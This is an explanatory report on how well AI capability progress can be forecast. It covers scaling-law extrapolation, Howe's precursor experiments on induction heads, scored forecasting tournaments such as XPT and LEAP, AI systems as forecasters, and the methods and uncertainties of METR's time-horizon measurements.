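The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. Before training finished, it also recorded predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve programming exercises from the HumanEval benchmark, based on models that used at most a thousandth of the computation.

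OpenAI made the problem easier by averaging the logarithm of the success rate, which changes smoothly, and by leaving out the 15 hardest exercises. A success rate could be extrapolated only if the small models solved the exercise at least occasionally. OpenAI sorted the remaining exercises into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for all but the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

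The method therefore extrapolated from an ability that the small models already had to some degree. It could not have forecast one they lacked completely, and OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". For example, on a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Letting a model try each problem many times, and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, can reveal very weak abilities. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that the number of attempts affects how predictable the trend is.

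Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case, in which every available model scores no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task, lets weaker models beat chance, and that more examples let still weaker models do so. They varied the number of examples and recorded the loss at which models began to succeed. They then extended this curve to predict the loss at which a model with no fine-tuning, given only the few examples in its prompt, would acquire the ability.

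They fitted the curve using models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. This was a backtest, since the larger models already existed. They also predicted that Meta's Llama 2 series would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion.

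The method worked only over a short range. On the best benchmark, it predicted the ability from up to 4.3 times less computation than the ability required, and on the worst, from only 1.9 times less. Snell and colleagues say this falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation.

These ratios can be converted into months or years of notice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, reports that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a ratio of 4.3 gives about eleven months' notice, 1.9 gives about five months, and 1,000 gives more than four years. The real notice would be shorter, because training methods also become more efficient each year.

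Later studies found that even ordinary extrapolation often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and performance in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse as loss fell, went up and down, was too noisy to read, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The experimental set-up also mattered. Two research groups tested models on the CommonsenseQA benchmark, and one found a clean trend while the other, which offered fewer answer choices, found an irregular one.

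Better methods have reduced the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to do the extrapolation, and its average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. But the average error can be low even when the method misses a sudden jump on one task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a survey from August, concludes that choosing scores carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it. It also describes evidence that models with the same loss and training data have similar abilities. Successive generations of commercial models rarely have the same training data.

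### The same model, trained ten times

Forecasts based on model size alone also leave out the role of chance. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small public models, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting values. One test was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text.

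In each successful run, the ability appeared suddenly, at a point in training that varied from run to run. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier tokens it uses when predicting the next one. The important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text just before a jump and concentrated it on the relevant tokens just after. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the earlier version of the model, the earlier version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the change in attention caused the jump, since they changed nothing else in the earlier model.

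Forecasters can therefore use model size to estimate how likely a training run is to acquire an ability and when runs of that size typically do. To predict when a particular run will acquire it, they need evidence from that run.

### Howe's forecasts of induction

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for such a sign for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. For example, if "Mary Smith" appeared earlier, a model with induction will predict "Smith" the next time it reads "Mary". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Olsson and colleagues on 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

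Induction needs two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head, in an early layer, records which token came before each token. An induction head, in a later layer, uses this record to find what followed the current token last time. Because the later head depends on the earlier one, Howe used the formation of the previous-token head as the precursor.

Howe trained 30 two-layer networks with the same design and data but different random starting values. They learned an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and passages repeated at varying distances. Howe considered a network to have acquired induction once repeating a sequence raised the network's probability for the correct tokens about sevenfold at two checks in a row.

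The 30 networks acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, in almost exactly the same order as their previous-token heads had formed. The rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training run.

Howe also tried the best possible alarm based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and in the worst case the alarm came 25 steps late. Howe had planned to compare the two rules on rank correlation alone, and admits this was a mistake, because a rule that only detects each jump as it happens can still order the runs almost perfectly.

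The precursor also gave useful ranges. Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of the range, and the other 15 all acquired induction within their predicted 300-step ranges. A forecast based only on the results of earlier runs would have needed a range of about 1,750 steps, but it could have been made before training began. Howe's came when about 85% of the wait for induction was over.

### Training runs in which the ability cannot form

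A precursor also must not appear when no event is coming. Ordinary training runs offer few chances to test this if nearly all of them acquire the ability, so Howe created cases where it should not emerge. Ten networks learned the same language with all the repetition removed, so induction would not help them. Another five had only one layer, which makes induction impossible.

The precursor gave no false alarms in either group. Howe had expected some in the ten runs without repetition, and worked out afterwards why there were none. In this language the current token was enough to predict the next one, so a network gained nothing by looking further back unless passages repeated. Zero false alarms in ten runs also does not rule out a high false alarm rate, because a rule with a true rate of 26% would produce that result one time in twenty.

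Howe then designed a second language to make the precursor fail. In it, the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even without repetition. In ten runs where induction could not form, the head appeared every time, so the precursor gave a false alarm in each run. A developer who had tested the precursor only on the first language would not have discovered this problem.

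The fix was to require, at the same check, that the previous-token head had formed and that the model had already become slightly better at copying. Copying alone was unreliable, because it gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs in the second language and had not helped predict timing in the first. Together, the two signals gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs of either language. In the ten runs of the second language that could learn induction, they predicted the exact order in which the runs learned it, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

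### Three blind tests

Howe next ran three prospective tests:

| What Howe changed | Forecast range for induction | Runs inside the range | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 | none |

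Howe changed the rule from a fixed number of steps to a multiple of the alarm time because the fixed number would have failed under some training conditions. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, made the lead time 2.27 times as long, and halving the amount of text per step had a similar effect. But across 80 runs under many conditions, the alarm came at a fairly constant point, about 84% of the way through the wait.

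The new rule was easier to satisfy. For an alarm at step 5,500, the old range was 300 steps wide and the new one is 1,375, which makes five out of five less impressive. But all five results were within about 3% of Howe's central forecast, much closer than the range required. Howe doesn't know why the fraction is 84%, or whether it would be the same for another ability.

Some of Howe's other ideas failed. Howe had earlier used 466 runs to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. One precursor appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning in those runs, but it failed on fresh ones. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to speed up or delay grokking, rather than grokking itself. A forecasting rule with few false alarms under normal training also stopped giving advance warning when Howe changed the training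 method. Developers often change their methods, so this may be a serious problem for any alarm they tune on past models.

### What a frontier developer lacks

Howe's experiments are the most careful test so far of a precursor for a sudden ability, but they cover only one ability, induction, in very small models, and researchers already knew how induction works. Howe also found that the previous-token head appeared before induction in seven series of public models from three families, the largest with about a billion parameters. But the five Pythia series all acquired induction at the same recorded point in training, so Howe couldn't use them to test whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

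For most abilities that worry safety researchers, such as planning a cyberattack, nobody knows of an equivalent to the previous-token head. Finding one would require working out how a model performs the task internally. Howe's method can only test a candidate once someone has proposed it.

Even with a candidate precursor, a frontier developer would lack repeated runs to test it on, because developers train each frontier model once. One run can't show how much the date an ability appears varies by chance, or whether the precursor tracks that date. Howe did 30 runs on a single consumer graphics card. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of one frontier training run at about $500 million, so 30 would cost about $15 billion.

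The lack of blocked runs is worse, because without them nobody can measure the false alarm rate. Howe's second language shows how misleading a precursor can be when the internal part it relies on is also useful for something else, and parts of a large model may have many uses. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the work's most practical lesson for developers, who could create these runs by removing the training data that an ability depends on. Bengio and colleagues mention research in which data filtering stopped models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, and such models could serve as blocked runs for that ability. Using smaller models would make this affordable, but developers would have to assume that larger models have the same false alarm rate.

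Monitoring only the initial training would also miss abilities that appear later. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve models after that stage, by refining them for particular tasks or letting them use more computation per answer. In one of their examples of a sudden jump, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. An alarm based on initial training could not have predicted when that jump would happen, because the jump depended on someone finding the right prompt.

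Bengio and colleagues published their review in February 2026, before Howe's experiments, and took no firm position on whether such leaps can be foreseen. They write that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. Researchers also can't yet tell whether new methods will make the leaps easier to forecast. Howe's results give some reason for optimism about abilities that researchers understand well, but they don't settle the question for other abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments could underestimate a fast-growing ability or overreact to an advance with little practical use, and they call planning for several scenarios essential.

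## Forecasting tournaments scored against AI progress

Most AI abilities have no tested precursor, so decision-makers rely largely on people's judgement. Since 2022, researchers have collected thousands of judgement-based forecasts about AI, and some can now be scored because their questions have resolved.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some participants were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in past tournaments. The organisers also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

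By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them asked how well AI would do on tests. The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had placed on what happened:

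| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

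The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the experts did better on all four AI questions. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may simply expect more progress in their own fields, which would explain why they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

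Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute says this is because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

A forecaster who always predicts "no change" looks accurate until a rare event happens. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It takes 50 years on average to happen, and until then a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who says 2%. Even after 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, their Brier scores are almost equal, with squared errors adding up to 1.00 for the 0% forecaster and 0.98 for the 2% forecaster.

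Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels errors when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI progress.

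### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Institute started a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of its questions concern 2030 or later, but several of its short-run forecasts have already proved too low.

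In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

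This miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems. A reader commenting on the Institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, so solving four more problems raised the best score from 7% to 33%.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is harder to excuse. METR tests AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked what the best time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

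On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained. The panellists had expected the figure to slightly more than double in eight months, but it doubled in under three weeks.

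Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, describes other misses in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

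### Forecasts for 2025 and for mathematics

Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made about 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest newsletter. The table compares their median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results:

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
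| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while predicting no change from the earlier scores would have been off by 30. Epoch AI called the benchmark forecasts mostly close, but it did so before the OSWorld result was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error on that benchmark.

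Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Many respondents had expected developers to avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny. Forecasting a benchmark score therefore partly involves predicting what companies will choose to publish.

The forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern, forecasting that 2% of Americans would call computers and advancing technology the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

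The respondents were not typical of the public. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines later did just as well, so expecting them early does not seem to explain the group's success in a year of fast progress.

AI researchers' forecasts were far worse on mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. They estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

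Todd also compared groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments the leaders predict within six months take six to 18 months. The fast-progress scenario *AI 2027* also did relatively well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put actual progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%.

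The comparison is informal because company leaders generally made their predictions in speeches and essays, often without the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score. They also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress whatever the evidence, and a group that always does so will look prescient when progress is fast, even if it has no forecasting skill.

### Bias or a few correlated surprises

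The same improvements in language models raised scores on all four AI tests in the 2022 tournament, so the four outcomes were not independent. If they had been, the probability of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts', and bad luck would be a poor explanation, especially for the superforecasters' errors. If one surprise caused all four outcomes, their joint probability could have been as high as the lowest probability each group gave to any one of them, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Even good forecasters will occasionally see events happen that they considered that unlikely.

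The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that forecasting researchers disagree about why AI progress outpaced forecasts. Some think people made one big correlated error about AI between 2022 and 2026, and expect progress to fall back towards the forecasts. Others suspect that the usual method of good forecasters, starting from a base rate and adjusting it a little, fails for AI. Starting from a big idea such as scaling laws usually produces worse forecasts, but for AI it may have produced better ones.

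LEAP's forecasters guessed too low even after seeing the jumps of 2023 and 2024. This suggests bias, because forecasters who learn from a surprise should then err in both directions. But when the panel forecasts a year's best score, any misses found before the year ends would be underestimates even if the panel had no bias. The best score can exceed a forecast in any month, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year is over.

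The questions in Epoch AI's review all closed at the end of 2025, so its forecasts don't have this problem. Most of the errors were underestimates, but the forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. Older evidence is mixed too. An analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks. By contrast, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 352 AI researchers' forecasts of 32 milestones with events six years later and found them about right overall.

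Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts, both of which suggest a correctable bias. First, Todd treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects only another two-point gain at 10% will forecast far too low. Second, Todd doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and so forecast roughly halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd corrected both by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since.

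Forecasts of AI progress probably are biased too low, but mainly for test scores and revenue. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Raising every AI forecast to correct for the recent misses would make the GDP and employment forecasts worse, and would overshoot on test scores too if progress slowed.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

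In May and June 2026, LEAP also asked respondents how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Respondents most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

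Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' median probability that it ever happens gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Five years without such an event would therefore be weak evidence against the experts' forecast.

The Institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The experts' written reasons suggest they see fast progress itself as a danger, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed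 about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one this large occurred.

In the 2022 tournament, the Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on any of the long-run risks. With only 38 questions, it could have missed a weak link. The short-run results therefore don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust, and neither people who are worried about catastrophe nor people who are not can cite the tournament as proof of better judgement.

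Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament that the format is poorly suited to such questions, because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. A forecast can also change the outcome. If a high probability of disaster persuades people to prevent it, the forecast will look wrong even though it was sound.

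These probabilities are still worth stating. A government deciding whether to pay for protection against a catastrophe relies on some probability, even if nobody writes it down. Under the cost-loss rule, refusing a measure that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent makes sense only if the probability is below 5%. Stating the number lets other people challenge it and track how it changes. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* also reasonably argues that alternatives such as scenario planning could be worse, because they may give people no way to notice that all their hypotheses are poor.

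### Belief and plausibility

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. A weather service can base a 5% chance of rain on thousands of similar days, but nobody has similar cases for an AI catastrophe. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes describing such risks with two further numbers, called Belief and Plausibility. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

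Lohn's example is a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one showing a star and two blank. The Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. Someone estimating a probability from the visible sides might say 1/3.

An expert's view of catastrophe can also be written as three numbers that add up to 1, for evidence that it will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. A probability of 25% could come from an expert with (0.25, 0.75, 0), who claims to know everything relevant, or from one with (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), who knows almost nothing. Plausibility, the sum of the first and third numbers, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

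Some disagreements may therefore reflect differences in how much forecasters think they don't know. Lohn describes a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could, in principle, see equally strong evidence that it will happen and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know, but nobody can tell whether this is so from the two probabilities alone. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

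Combining several experts' answers is much harder. Suppose one expert has a 15% Belief in catastrophe and another has 20%. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If both treat the rest as evidence against catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules is used. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming and adds that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities.

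The rule that gives a Belief of 3% also gives a Plausibility of 32%, so a policymaker whose threshold for acting is 5% still has to decide which number to use. Lohn's extra questions are worth asking because the answers show what a probability is based on, but the methods for combining those answers are harder to defend.

### A percentage of panellists

People can also misunderstand what a forecast's number measures. The Institute asked LEAP's experts what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest to reality. In the "rapid" scenario, AI condenses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. LEAP's first results presented the average answer for this scenario, 23%, as the chance that experts gave it of happening by 2030.

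The two questions can have very different answers. An expert might be almost certain that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario and that most of the others will choose a slower one. This expert would answer 23% but give the rapid scenario almost no chance of being the panel's most popular choice. After readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, the Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

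A 2026 LEAP question also depends on the panel's opinion, but forecasters answer it with a probability. The median expert gives an 80% chance that more than half of panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a competitive cost.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, an AI won a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human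 forecasters*. Ten professional forecasters narrowly beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in Metaculus's latest direct contest, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the gap was far from statistically significant.

The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench come from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally essential to their work. It also questions whether the AI systems do more than repeat prediction-market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, had clearly beaten the prices it was given.

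None of these contests shows much about rare events. The questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest all resolved within five months, and typical ones were about things like how many cars Tesla would deliver. A few hundred questions like these can't show whether a system's 1% forecast should be 3%. Metaculus also tells its own AI forecasters to favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions but could make them worse at forecasting a capability jump.

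AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the forecaster then raises all its estimates about AI without working out the consequences. They are now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can replay a game many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs.

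## METR's time-horizon trend and what was projected from it

Forecasters can also extend a measured trend. For AI, they most often use METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete. People have used it to project when AI will do a month of human work unaided, and the scenario *AI 2027* relies partly on it.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. As METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of each task's successful times, so one hour and four hours average out at two hours. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

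Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that give the best total logarithmic score on the actual passes and fails.

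Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 goes through all three points. The model's 50% horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, because 1/(1 + 15/60) = 80%. With a shallower curve of β = 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be one hour, but the 80% horizon would be six minutes.

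A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the AI's chances on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

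### The doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, by about 2030.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks. It removed 15, added 73 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run trend stayed the same, but the recent trend became faster:

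| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Time to go from 1 hour to 167 hours at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 4.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.8 years |

The recent trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The choice of tasks therefore changed the estimated speed of AI progress by about a quarter. The choice of starting year matters even more, and a forecaster can use the same table to get anything from under two years to four years.

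In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher median to allow for the faster recent trend. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. By March the forecast already looked much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

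### What the interval covers

METR publishes a 95% interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR redraws its tasks at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the curve. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
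| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6 |

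To measure a horizon well, METR needs many tasks that the model passes and many that it fails. Opus 4.5 passed so many of the old tasks that METR could barely put an upper limit on its ability. Adding long tasks fixed this, but within weeks Opus 4.6 was too capable for the new set to measure well. METR's David Rein wrote of that result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower, but METR warned when it published the figure that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

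The intervals are wide, but they account only for random variation in which tasks are in the set and how the attempts turned out. They leave out several other sources of error, which METR examined in March 2026 using Opus 4.6.

One is the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logarithmic score heavily penalises a curve that gives such a task a 99.9% chance of success. The fitting procedure therefore produces a shallower curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. This change could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

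METR had also made the curves too shallow by mistake, because its fitting procedure penalized steep curves until 3 March 2026. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and it had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than estimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers it by 40%, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of these tasks.

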